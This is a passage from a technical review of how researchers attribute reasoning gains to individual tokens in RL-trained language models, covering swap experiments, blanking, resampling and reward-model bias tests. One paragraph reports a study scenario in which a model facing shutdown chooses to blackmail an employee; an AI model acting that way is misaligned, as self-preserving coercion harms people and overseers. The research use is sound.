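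Part of this advantage arises because the shift rule depends on which token the base model has drawn. Suppose training has raised "wait" from 50% to 90% after some prefix, and the only alternative is "so". A divergence rule replaces the base model's token every time it reaches this prefix. The shift rule replaces it only if it is "so", whose shift is ln(0.10 / 0.50) = −1.61, so it makes half as many replacements. It also produces "wait" too often, 50% + 50% × 90% = 95% of the time rather than the trained model's 90%. The shift rule would need fewer replacements even if both rules selected the same positions. It is an efficient way to find tokens that training has made less likely, but its efficiency does not show that these tokens matter more to the answer.

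The team also exaggerated the changes that training had made, by multiplying the trained model's probabilities at the selected positions by exp(γ × shift) and rescaling them. For DAPO, the best of ten settings raised accuracy from 51.67% to 55.42% at the same threshold. All ten were tested on the same 30 problems, and the others scored between 51.88% and 54.90%, so the real gain is probably smaller.

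### Training with weighted tokens

If a few divergent tokens produce the gains, giving them more weight during training might increase the gains further. *Sparse but Critical* tests this by multiplying each token's advantage by

1 + 0.3 × [sigmoid(α × KL) − 0.5].

Here KL estimates how far the latest updates have moved the policy at that position, not how far the policy is from the base model. A positive α raises the weight of strongly changed tokens to at most 1.15, and a negative α lowers it to no lower than 0.85.

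*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* uses the signed shift only indirectly. Tokens with large positive shifts tend to have low probabilities, so the team multiplied each advantage by 1 + 0.2 × (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. They compared this with Yang and colleagues' opposite approach, which gives low-probability tokens less weight. All the results in the table are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with DAPO and tested on three mathematics benchmarks.

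| Experiment | Ordinary DAPO | More weight on the suspected tokens | More weight on the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by divergence | 42.5% | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| Weighting by probability | 42.1% | 43.8% | 43.1% |

In both experiments, opposite weightings improved average accuracy by similar amounts. The gains may be useful, but they are little evidence that the suspected tokens are the ones that matter. Favouring rare tokens had a clearer advantage when the model got 16 attempts at each problem, solving 62.3% of problems compared with 53.6% for the opposite weighting. However, the two runs also used different clipping limits, so the difference may not be due to the weighting alone. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, favouring rare tokens raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 46.8%.

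### What RL Brings to Reasoning

The swaps so far show that the trained model's choices help as a group, but not what kind of choices they are. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested several explanations on one pair of models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and gave the original and trained models all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Training raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32% and the use of "wait" from 0.3 to about 5.7 times per answer.

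They first asked whether training had only made the model's likely answers even more likely. To imitate this, they sampled whole answers from the base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, accuracy rose from 71.10% to 73.45%, but the trained model reached 84.37%. On the AIME problems, the method did not consistently improve accuracy.

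The second test, a forward swap called RL-Replace, inserts the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ and samples from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy rose to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval: 77.0% to 108.6%). For two other pairs of models on MATH-500, RL-Replace recovered 88.6% and 86.5% of the gain. Answers also grew from an average of 3,248 tokens to 6,217, almost as long as the trained model's.

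All 1,920 answers from RL-Replace began with "Alright", so the third test forced the base model to begin with that word and generate the rest without swaps. Accuracy rose to 13.23%, and this increase was 35% of the gain. The later swaps added 5.2 percentage points, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.6.

The researchers also found that the swaps carried over only part of the trained model's lack of variety. With 256 attempts per problem, RL-Replace solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. RL-Replace's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Taking 92% of whole answers from the trained model and the rest from the base model solved 61.45%, so RL-Replace's advantage over the trained model seems to come from combining the two models within an answer. The trained model's token choices can evidently be useful in texts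 that it would rarely write itself.

### Forcing the base model to write "wait"

If words such as "wait" caused the improvement, inserting them should help the base model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with several fixed rules for inserting the words, none of which uses the trained model while the base model generates text.

| Change to the base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.00% |
| Force "wait" at section headers that follow a formula | 4.48% |
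| Force "Re", as in "Re-examining", by a similar rule | 4.32% |
| Force both | 2.29% |
| Force "wait" whenever it is among the five most probable tokens | 6.25% |
| Begin with "Alright" and force "wait" | 0.26% |
| Multiply the odds of "Re" by about 7 | 8.54% |
| Multiply the odds of "Re" by about 55 | 8.49% |
| RL-Replace, for comparison | 18.44% |

None of the rules improved accuracy. The base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, so the small drops from raising the odds of "Re" could be due to chance. The drops from forcing words are too large to be explained this way.

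With the rule that used the five most probable tokens, accuracy was 7.95% in answers where the rule never applied, 1.81% in answers with one to five insertions of "wait", and zero in the 282 answers with six or more. An answer that is already going wrong may have more places where the rule inserts the word, so these figures don't prove that each extra "wait" did more harm.

Comparing the results with the base model's own accuracy avoids this problem, because if the rule never applies, the answer is one the base model would have written anyway. Without the rule, the base model gets about 192 of 1,920 answers right. The 1,472 answers that the rule left alone included 117 right ones, so without the rule the other 448 should have included about 75, but they included three. Even at the base model's lowest accuracy of 8.2%, about 40 would be expected. The insertions themselves must have caused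 most of the drop in accuracy.

Yet RL-Replace raised accuracy with answers that contained "wait" 5.74 times on average and came mostly from the same base model. The advantage of "wait" depends on the prefix, and a fixed rule inserts the word after many prefixes where it has no advantage.

One problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. In an answer from RL-Replace, the base model had found 51 pairs in one family of solutions and 67 in another, and added them to get 118. Its most likely next token was a new section header. The trained model supplied "Wait" instead, and the text that followed checked whether the two families overlapped. They shared one pair, so the answer was 117. The base model alone never gave that answer in 16 attempts. A rule that inserts "wait" after every calculation would have interrupted many sums that needed no check.

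Even a well-placed "Wait" is not enough to correct a mistake. In a geometry problem, the trained model supplied "Wait" just after the answer had assumed that a rhombus's diagonals lay on the coordinate axes. The next sentences correctly raised doubt about this assumption, but the rest of the answer still relied on it and reached a wrong result.

Reflective words were also a small part of what the trained model contributed. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 swaps from 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About 75% changed ordinary content words, often only the phrasing, while opening words, pauses and "Re" together made up 2.6%. Another 2.2% changed numbers, or about five per answer. Some of these corrected a value that the problem ruled out, so the trained model sometimes supplied part of the mathematics directly. Repeating the experiment without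 swapping numbers would show how much the number swaps contributed.

Reflective words could still have been important despite these counts, since a rare swap can have a large effect. The researchers suggest testing this more directly by keeping only the reflective swaps at the positions the trained model chose and comparing them with a rule that inserts the same words equally often. The evidence so far shows that more reflective words alone are not sufficient, but it doesn't show how much the well-placed ones contribute.

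### Which position and which token

Swapping a token involves choosing where to intervene and which token to insert. In cross-sampling and RL-Replace, the trained model influences both choices. It also influences the positions where no token is swapped, because the software keeps the base model's token only after checking that the two models roughly agree. Other experiments separate the two choices.

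| How the position is chosen | Source of the token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens differ | Trained model | 18.44% in Zhang and colleagues' test |
| Top tokens differ | Base model's top token | 14.74% in the same test |
| Top tokens differ | Random choice from the base model's top 20 | No better than the base model in Akgül and colleagues' test |
| High base-model entropy | Trained model | Full recovery in one of Akgül and colleagues' four pairs, and close to it in another |
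| At random | Trained model | Slow improvement in the Qwen team's tests |

The second row includes the "Alright" opening, so it should be compared with 13.23%. Making the base model output its own top token at the right positions adds only 1.5 points to that figure, while using the trained model's tokens adds 5.2. The fourth row shows that choosing useful positions doesn't require the trained model, so its main contribution is the choice of token. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about positions with a classifier that used only the base model's confidence and the token's position. It ranked a high-divergence position above another position about 97% of the time.

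The random controls are weaker than they look, because a random choice from the top 20 will often be a poor token. Akgül and colleagues may therefore mostly have measured the harm from bad tokens. A fairer control would insert the base model's second choice or draw from its usual distribution. Zhang and colleagues also tried random alternatives on a small set of very hard problems. Random tokens led to 0 correct answers out of 480, compared with 3 for the trained model's tokens. If the two methods were equally good, all three successes would still come from the trained model's tokens about 12% of the time, and the researchers treat the comparison as only qualitative.

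Under DAPO, the two models barely differ at more than 83% of positions, so most swaps at random positions change nothing that matters. Of 400 random swaps, fewer than 70 would fall where the models differ noticeably. This control therefore confirms that swaps have to occur where the models disagree, but it provides little evidence about whether large disagreements matter more than small ones. To test that, an experimenter would have to match the number of tokens that actually change.

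*Sparse but Critical* reports a random-position control only for forward swaps with DAPO on the 2024 AIME. The reverse swaps also need a control that replaces tokens with the trained model's own less likely choices. Without it, some of the fall in accuracy could come from disturbing the trained model's text, regardless of which tokens the base model would have chosen.

### The effect of one swap

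In the forward test with SimpleRL, changing 38 tokens raised accuracy by about 17 points, an average of 0.44 points per token. With DAPO, the average was about 0.13 points per token. An accuracy of 25% measured on 960 answers has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, so the experiment is far too small to detect the effect of a single typical swap.

The averages may also hide large differences between swaps. The twentieth swap might insert "wait" in one answer and "the" in another. Swaps happen in order through the text, so a higher limit adds later positions as well as more swaps, and each swap changes the prefix that determines where the next ones occur. The effect of one swap can also depend on the others. For a few problems in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, a small number of replacements lowered accuracy and a larger number raised it again. The Qwen team suspect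 that the base model could not continue properly from unfamiliar tokens until the trained model supplied more of the text.

The forced "Alright" is the only case here in which researchers changed a single token at the same place in every answer and let the base model write the rest. The gain of 3.2 points is the effect of that word at that position, including its effect on what the base model wrote next. Measuring the effect of any other swap would require the same kind of test at that swap's own prefix.

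## Generation experiments: changing one token and rerunning the model

The measured effect of a token depends on what replaces it and on whether the model regenerates the text that follows. Suppose a model is asked for half of 17 × 6 and writes "17 × 6 = 102. Half of 102 is 51, so the answer is 51." If the experimenter blanks out the first "102" and keeps the rest, the token appears unimportant, because the later text repeats the number and gives the result, so the model will almost certainly still answer 51. If the experimenter instead changes it to "112" and deletes everything after it, the model may continue with "Half of 112 is 56", which would make the token appear decisive.

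The table compares four methods. A pass is one run of the model over a text, and continuing greedily means always taking the most probable next token.

| Method | Later text | What it estimates | Cost for an answer of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank out the token | Kept | How much the model relies on the token when it reads the answer off the finished text | 1,000 passes, no new text |
| Insert the second most probable token and continue greedily | Rewritten once | Whether one alternative leads to a wrong answer along one path | 1,000 continuations |
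| Resample with and without the token | Rewritten many times | How much the token changes the chance of a right answer | 100,000 continuations, at 100 per position |
| Gradient | Kept | How strongly the answer responds to a tiny change in the token | One extra pass forwards and backwards |

Only resampling estimates the token advantage described in the theory section. Training methods mostly use the tests that need less compute, because generating thousands of extra continuations for every rollout would take far too much.

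### Blanking out a token

Li and colleagues' blanking test is part of a training method called Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping (OAR). The test replaces a token with a padding marker, and the token's perturbation score is

score of token t = KL(P ‖ P₋ₜ),

where P is the distribution over answers with the full text and P₋ₜ is the distribution with token t blanked out. If the answer is a single token and the score is 0.02, blanking out token t changed the probability of the right answer by at most √(0.02 / 2), or 10 percentage points. This limit holds only while the later text stays the same.

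The score measures how strongly a token influences the model's own answer, right or wrong, but not the direction of that influence. In a failed rollout, a token that pushed the model towards the error and a token that pushed against it can both score highly, and OAR then gives both a larger share of the penalty.

Keeping the later text also means the test measures how the model reads its answer from that text, which can differ from how it found the answer. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that a single pass must be enough to read the answer off the finished reasoning. On two mathematics benchmarks, erasing the reasoning lowered open models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points, while shuffling its sentences did not lower it. An early decision to try coordinates may have been essential for finding the answer, but by the end the model can ignore that decision and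 copy the result.

**Redundant tokens** can hide each other's effects when they are removed one at a time. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 99% with the full text, 98% if either copy of "102" is missing and 30% if both are missing. Blanking out one copy at a time gives each an effect of 1 point, although blanking out both lowers the probability by 69 points. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents, where removing one agent changes little if a clone does the same work. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, averages over the orders in which the copies could be removed and gives each 34.5 points. Calculating it exactly requires every combination of tokens, and 20 tokens have more than a million combinations.

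Khandoga and colleagues blank out whole stretches of reasoning, such as an equation, instead of single tokens. This reduces the number of passes per solution from 200–500 to 5–10. In one example, the last calculation, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, gets the lowest score of any step, although 28 is the answer. They explain that the subtraction is mechanical once the other numbers are known. But the next sentence also states the answer, so the model could have copied it from there.

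They also found that 3.5% of stretches made the answer more likely when blanked out. They call these distractors and note that 76.1% of them occurred in incorrect solutions. However, 83% of all stretches came from incorrect solutions, so distractors were rarer there (3.2%) than in correct ones (4.9%). Because the score refers to the model's own answer, a "distractor" in an incorrect solution was text that made the wrong answer less likely.

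Padding also makes the input unnatural. Models hardly ever see it in the middle of a sentence during training, so the answer may change because the text is unusual and not because information is missing. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that longer stretches scored higher, which could mean that longer stretches contain more reasoning or that more padding disrupts the model more.

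Another method leaves the token in place and stops the model from attending to it. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) argues that this avoids unnatural input. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which used a similar technique, takes the opposite view because the model never learned to work with part of its attention blocked. It therefore compared the results with those from resampling. The two measures of how strongly one sentence affects another had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects while resampling includes indirect ones.

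### The gradient shortcut

Blanking out tokens slows training. Li and colleagues measured a training time per token 4.2 times that of ordinary GRPO when they ran many passes in parallel, and 18.7 times when they ran the passes one after another. Their gradient score reduces the ratio to 1.4.

It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The software adds a little random noise to every embedding in the reasoning and measures the divergence J between the original answer probabilities and the new ones. It then computes g_t, the rate at which J changes with each number in token t's embedding e_t. The score is

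|g_t · e_t|.

One backward pass gives this for every token. The noise is necessary because without it J is zero, its minimum, so the gradient would also be zero for every token.

A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but replacing "plus" with "minus" is a large change. The score also depends on the random noise the software drew. It keeps the later text fixed, so one token's effect can still be hidden when another token carries the same information.

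### Replacing a token and continuing greedily

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, used substitution to choose tokens for supervised fine-tuning. They collected a model's correct greedy solutions to grade-school word problems. At each position, they replaced the token with the second most probable one and let the model finish greedily, then did the same with the third. If both new solutions were wrong, they called the original token critical. Often fewer than 12% of tokens were critical. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on these tokens alone gave an average accuracy of 59.2% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 52.8% when training on all tokens and 55.4% when training on an equal number of high-entropy tokens.

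Entropy is a poor substitute for this test because a model can be uncertain between words that lead to the same result. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's". Substituting the second most probable token can also mislead when the model is nearly certain of the first. After "17 × 6 = 10", the second most probable token may have a probability of one in a million, so the test shows what happens after a mistake the model would almost never make.

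Li and colleagues checked their scores against the substitution test on 500 solutions, trying only the second most probable token as a replacement. Tokens with high perturbation or gradient scores included more of the cases where the replacement turned a correct solution wrong than tokens with high entropy did, and the perturbation score did best. This is useful evidence because the model rewrites the later text in the substitution test but not when the scores are computed.

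However, each token gets only one rerun. If the original solution was a random sample, a rerun from the same point might fail even with the original token in place. Suppose this happens 30% of the time. A replacement that makes no difference will then flip the answer in 30% of reruns. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 tokens in a solution matter, and that replacing one of these flips the answer 80% of the time.

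| | Number of tokens | Flagged after one flip in one rerun | Flagged after at least 12 flips in 20 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that make no difference | 950 | 285 | 5 |
| Tokens that matter | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Share of flagged tokens that matter | | 12% | 91% |

With one rerun, seven out of eight flagged tokens make no difference. This also makes it hard to judge a score by how many flips are among its top-ranked tokens. Even a perfect score, which ranked the 50 important tokens first, would have only 40 of the 325 flips in its top 50.

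Greedy decoding makes the result of a replacement repeatable, but it doesn't remove the noise. The result still comes from a single continuation, and a harmless change of wording could have produced a different one. Ruan and colleagues partly guard against this because their original solutions were also decoded greedily, so keeping the original token would have reproduced the correct answer. For randomly sampled solutions, the experimenter should also rerun the model with the original token in place.

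Even a handful of reruns is too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sampled four continuations from various points in a solution and looked for points where at least three were right. A point with a true success rate of 50% meets that threshold by chance 31% of the time. Bulut therefore ran four more continuations in 148 cases that had one to three successes. Of the eight continuations, at most two were right in 55 cases, at least six in 38, and three to five in the other 55, so many positions do not reliably lead to either success or failure.

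Bulut also found that a length limit can create false effects. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, one of his models seemed to have sudden breakthroughs partway through its solutions, but these were just the points from which it could finish within the limit. With 4,096 tokens, it solved the same problems when continuing from the first 16 tokens of its reasoning. A tight limit could also make "wait" look harmful in a rerun, just because the word makes the answer longer.

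### Resampling many continuations

Detecting a small effect takes hundreds of continuations. If the model fails 30% of the time with one token and 35% with another, the difference reaches twice its standard error only at about 700 continuations with each token.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced resampling along a whole answer to look for tokens where the outcome changes abruptly. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Forking Fast* by examining how much of the variation between tokens is real. They took greedy answers to multiple-choice questions and, at each position, sampled continuations from every next token with a probability of at least 5%. With 20 continuations per option, the estimated chance of each final answer fluctuated from token to token, but with 1,000 it was nearly flat except for a few sharp changes. Most of the apparent variation was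 sampling noise, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

When the outcome is either right or wrong, the change in this curve from one position to the next is the token advantage. Greedy answers contain many tokens that the model nearly always writes, and the advantages of these tokens are close to zero, so the curve can be flat even where an alternative token would have been harmful.

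Testing two models on the 100 questions, with 200 continuations per option, took 1.77 billion tokens, even though one model was resampled only once per sentence. Bigelow and colleagues reduce the sampling needed by pooling the counts from neighbouring positions between sharp changes. With 30 continuations and measurements every four tokens, this had the same effect as taking about 3.3 times as many samples. But pooling did slightly worse than the raw counts around the largest changes, which matter most for attribution.

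#### Thought Anchors

Bogdan and colleagues resampled by sentence rather than by token. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The average solution had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Generating 100 rollouts for each sentence of such a solution takes roughly 30 million tokens, compared with about 900 million for 100 rollouts per token.

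One experiment measured the effect of each sentence by generating 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, the experiment used only the rollouts whose new sentence had a different meaning, then calculated the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers in the two sets. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than sentences that contained calculations.

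Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence produced a different ranking, with calculations first. In one problem, the model was heading for a wrong answer until its thirteenth sentence, where it introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at this sentence, but forcing an answer there did not, because the model had not yet done the conversion. Conversely, a calculation may have little effect in resampling because the model will do it anyway once the plan is in place.

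Noise inflates divergences estimated from small samples, because a divergence can't be negative. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts on each side, a sentence with no effect scores about 0.01 on average, rather than zero.

#### When the model repeats or repairs what was removed

After resampling, the model can still write the content that the experimenter removed. If it skips "check the units" but writes it two sentences later, the measured effect of removing it is small, even though the idea may be essential. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this by resampling repeatedly until the content no longer reappears, and they calculate a sentence's effect only from rollouts in which nothing similar appears later.

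They applied this to a scenario in which a model faces shutdown and can blackmail an employee. Statements about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. This second result is weaker than it looks, because selecting rollouts by their later text reintroduces confounding. A rollout may contain no blackmail plan because something unrelated had already led the model to a different action. Ordinary resampling avoids this by selecting only on the sentence at the point of change.

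Macar and colleagues also compared different sources of replacement text. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail mostly had effects near zero, as did sentences from other models. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Replacements that the model could plausibly have written are therefore a better test of its normal behaviour.

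In another experiment, on screening job applicants, responses containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" rejected the applicant 99% of the time. A search for words associated with rejection would have ranked this sentence near the top, but its effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

Models can also recover from edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit, including false facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia, at five points in correct solutions. They sampled eight continuations after each edit. In most cases, nine open models recovered almost perfectly, though less well from early edits. This result overstates how harmless the edits were, because the researchers used only problems that every model could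 solve and counted five right answers out of eight as a recovery.

Even when the model recovered and gave the right final answer, irrelevant or misleading insertions could make its reasoning more than 200% longer. Paraphrasing shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy, and also removed expressions of doubt such as "wait". Recording only whether the answer is right misses the extra length, and may make a bad token appear to have no effect because a later "wait" led the model to correct it.

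Long solutions often contain much more text than the model needs to reach its answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) stopped four reasoning models after each step of their correct solutions and made them answer. On average, the models could do without the last 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures may be somewhat high because the study counted the first right answer, even if it was a lucky guess. But they suggest that many tokens near the end of a solution will have no measurable effect on accuracy, even if they look important.

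### Training gains as a test of the scores

Researchers often validate token scores by training with them. OAR multiplies the rollout advantage by up to three for tokens that score above a threshold, and by less than one for tokens below it. It then rescales these weights to average 1, which keeps the total credit in a rollout the same. Li and colleagues report these results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their average covers five benchmarks and includes, for three of them, the chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts. The last column averages only the single-attempt results.

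| How GRPO's credit is divided | Reported average | Single attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 57.3 | 56.0 |
| Random weights | 56.8 | 55.5 |
| Entropy | 57.9 | 56.8 |
| KTAE's associations with correctness | 59.0 | 57.7 |
| OAR's gradient scores | 59.2 | 57.8 |
| OAR's perturbation scores | 59.5 | 58.0 |

The random weights show that dividing credit unevenly does not by itself raise accuracy. But KTAE achieved about three-quarters of the gain from perturbation scores. If accuracy after training were a good measure of causal attribution, KTAE's scores would be nearly as good as OAR's, even though KTAE measures only association.

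The remaining gap of half a point is too small to favour either method. More than three-quarters of it comes from one result, for 32 attempts on the AMC 2023 competition, and KTAE did better on the 2025 AIME. Three of KTAE's results come from its developers' report, and they trained with groups of 16 rollouts, while Li and colleagues used eight. Repeated runs of the same baseline in Khandoga and colleagues' experiments had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points on a test of 1,319 problems, so random variation alone could produce a gap of this size.

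Scores that have little to do with a token's effect on the answer can also improve training. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, told a model either that a solution was brilliant and correct or that it was terrible and wrong, then measured how much each token's log-probability changed. Most tokens that shifted clearly under both descriptions shifted in the same direction both times. Words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But" often shifted a lot, while numbers and mathematical symbols mostly stayed the same. Giving less credit to the tokens with the largest shifts consistently improved on GRPO, although the size of a token's shift doesn't show whether the token affected the answer.

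Reversing the weights is a stronger control than randomising them. Khandoga and colleagues found that reversing them lowered accuracy, which suggests that their scores contain useful information. This doesn't show that the information is causal, because chains of equations were 11 times as common in their highest-scoring stretches as in low-scoring ones, and a rule that gave extra credit to anything containing an equation might have worked just as well. They did not test such a rule. Their method brought no improvement on programming problems. They suggest that this is because a program has many parts that must all be right, whereas a mathematics solution leads to a single answer. They also note that their software looked for arithmetic, not the structures that matter in code.

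Resampling would test the scores more directly. A researcher could pick 200 high-scoring and 200 low-scoring tokens, matched for type and position, and sample 100 continuations with each token and 100 with a plausible alternative. At 500 tokens per continuation, this would take 40 million tokens, about 2% of what Bigelow and colleagues used. The results would be too noisy to judge most individual tokens, but averaging over each group would show whether the high-scoring tokens change the chance of a right answer more than the low-scoring ones.

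## Scoring experiments: changing a token and grading the answer again

In an edited pair, the same grader scores a finished answer with and without a token, which isolates the grader's reaction to that token. Resampling combines this reaction with the effect of the later text, so it cannot measure the reaction alone. Edited pairs matter most when the grader is a person or a reward model, a neural network that usually learns from people's preferences between answers.

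### Edited pairs

One pair shows how the grader reacts in one answer, so researchers average over many. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a reward model's bias towards a feature as

effect = average of [R(prompt, answer with the feature) − R(prompt, answer without it)],

where R is the score and the two answers in each pair differ only in that feature.

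In an invented example, a reward model scores 100 descriptions of a city. It gives 8 points to vivid descriptions and 4 to plain ones, and the word "tapestry" adds 0.1.

| Answers | Number | Original score | Score after adding or removing "tapestry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid, with "tapestry" | 40 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Vivid, without it | 10 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Plain, with "tapestry" | 10 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Plain, without it | 40 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

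The 50 answers with "tapestry" average 7.3 and the 50 without it average 4.8, a gap of 2.5 points. But changing only that word moves each answer's score by just 0.1, so the other 2.4 points come from style. OpenAI's audit of its "goblin" reward compared unedited answers, so it could not separate the effect of the word from the effect of style.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found large differences of this kind in real reward models. Comparing average scores made the models seem much more sensitive to length than rewriting the answers did, and the paper suggests that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This is not settled, since *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) still found problems with length in five high-quality reward models. It also found biases towards the styles of particular models, so style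 is a realistic confounder.

### Edits that change more than the word

Deleting a word often breaks the sentence, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the answer without it, changing as little else as possible. Even a few unwanted changes can outweigh a small effect. If removing "tapestry" also made one in ten of the vivid answers containing it plain, their average score would fall by 0.5 instead of 0.1.

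Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero however many typos the researchers had added, while the estimates from single rewrites and from unedited reviews became less accurate as the number of typos grew.

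Double rewriting works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature. For example, if a word raises the score only in tidy text, comparing two tidy rewrites will show an effect that the word didn't have in the untidy original.

Wang and colleagues instead used rewriting models from three companies, reasoning that a bias appearing with all of them is less likely to come from one rewriter's habits. Adding the exact phrase "Hope this helps!" to the end of answers to Python debugging questions significantly raised their scores from Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. None of the sampled answers contained the phrase, so comparing unedited answers could not have revealed this preference. For the same reason, training might never reinforce the phrase.

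Comparing an answer with its edited version can also leave it unclear which feature affected the score. For questions about invented events, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that quoted a named official. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader edit, adding false but plausible details of any kind, and the score rose by 2.52 points on average. The quotation may have been just one example of the kind of detail that raises the score.

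Guessing what a grader rewards is unreliable without such tests. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, had GPT-4o explain why one answer scored higher than another. They then added the feature GPT-4o named to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For three reward models, both edits moved the scores in the predicted direction for only 35% to 38% of explanations. An explainer trained on the results of such edits reached at most 48%. Some of these failures may come from clumsy rewrites rather than wrong explanations.

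A placebo edit would help tell them apart. The same rewriter would replace an unrelated word in each answer, and the experimenter would subtract the change in score from the effect of the edit being tested.

### Do people prefer over-used words?

Many reward models learn from human judgements, so certain words may become common because raters like them. Juzek and Ward tested this twice. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they had ChatGPT-3.5 write two abstracts for each of 30 scientific papers, one with at least three words from a list of 21 over-used words and one with none. They recruited 201 people in India and analysed 607 ratings of these pairs. The raters showed no significant preference overall (p = 0.174). When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% of the ratings favoured the abstract without over-used words.

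Juzek and Ward acknowledge that forcing words into a text can spoil it. For example, if a paper doesn't report that one thing exceeds another, adding "surpasses" to its abstract will make the abstract worse, regardless of any preference for the word.

Their 2025 experiment, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoided this. For each of 50 papers, Llama Instruct wrote 500 abstracts from the same keywords, without instructions about vocabulary. Juzek and Ward scored each abstract by counting the words that Llama Instruct uses more than Llama Base, giving more weight to words with larger increases. They excluded abstracts with notorious words such as "delve". They paired each paper's highest-scoring abstract with its lowest-scoring one and used the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps and similar lengths. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast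 Asia, to resemble the workers who rate answers for AI companies. After they removed careless and very fast responses, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the higher-scoring abstract in 52.4% of them.

The two abstracts in each pair also differ in other words and perhaps in sentence structure, so these are not strictly edited pairs. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of below 0.01 suggests, because that test treats all the ratings as independent. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its reported z of 33.2 compares 52.4% with zero. Compared with 50%, the same figures give a z of about 1.5, which could easily be chance.

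If the preference is real, training could amplify it. Llama's developers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers while penalising drift from a reference model. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of writing one answer rather than the other by exp(d / β), where d is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A preference of 52.4% corresponds to d = ln(52.4 / 47.6) = 0.096. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise by a factor of 2.6.

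However, "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, does not fit this explanation. Llama Instruct used it about 84 times as often as Llama Base, although Base used it so rarely that the ratio is imprecise. In pairs where the higher-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", raters chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact, and it concerns only about a quarter of the pairs, so it may be chance. But the experiment provides no evidence that raters' liking for "nuanced" made the word common.

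### Graders that react to combinations

A word or other feature of an answer can have almost no effect on the score on average but a large effect for some prompts. Wang and colleagues found that putting answers into lists changed Skywork-V2-8B's score by an average of 0.02 points over a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 points when users asked for a how-to guide.

The effect can also depend on the other words in the answer. Suppose a grader likes one ornate word but finds two excessive:

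| | Without "delve" | With "delve" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "tapestry" | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| With "tapestry" | 5.3 | 4.6 |

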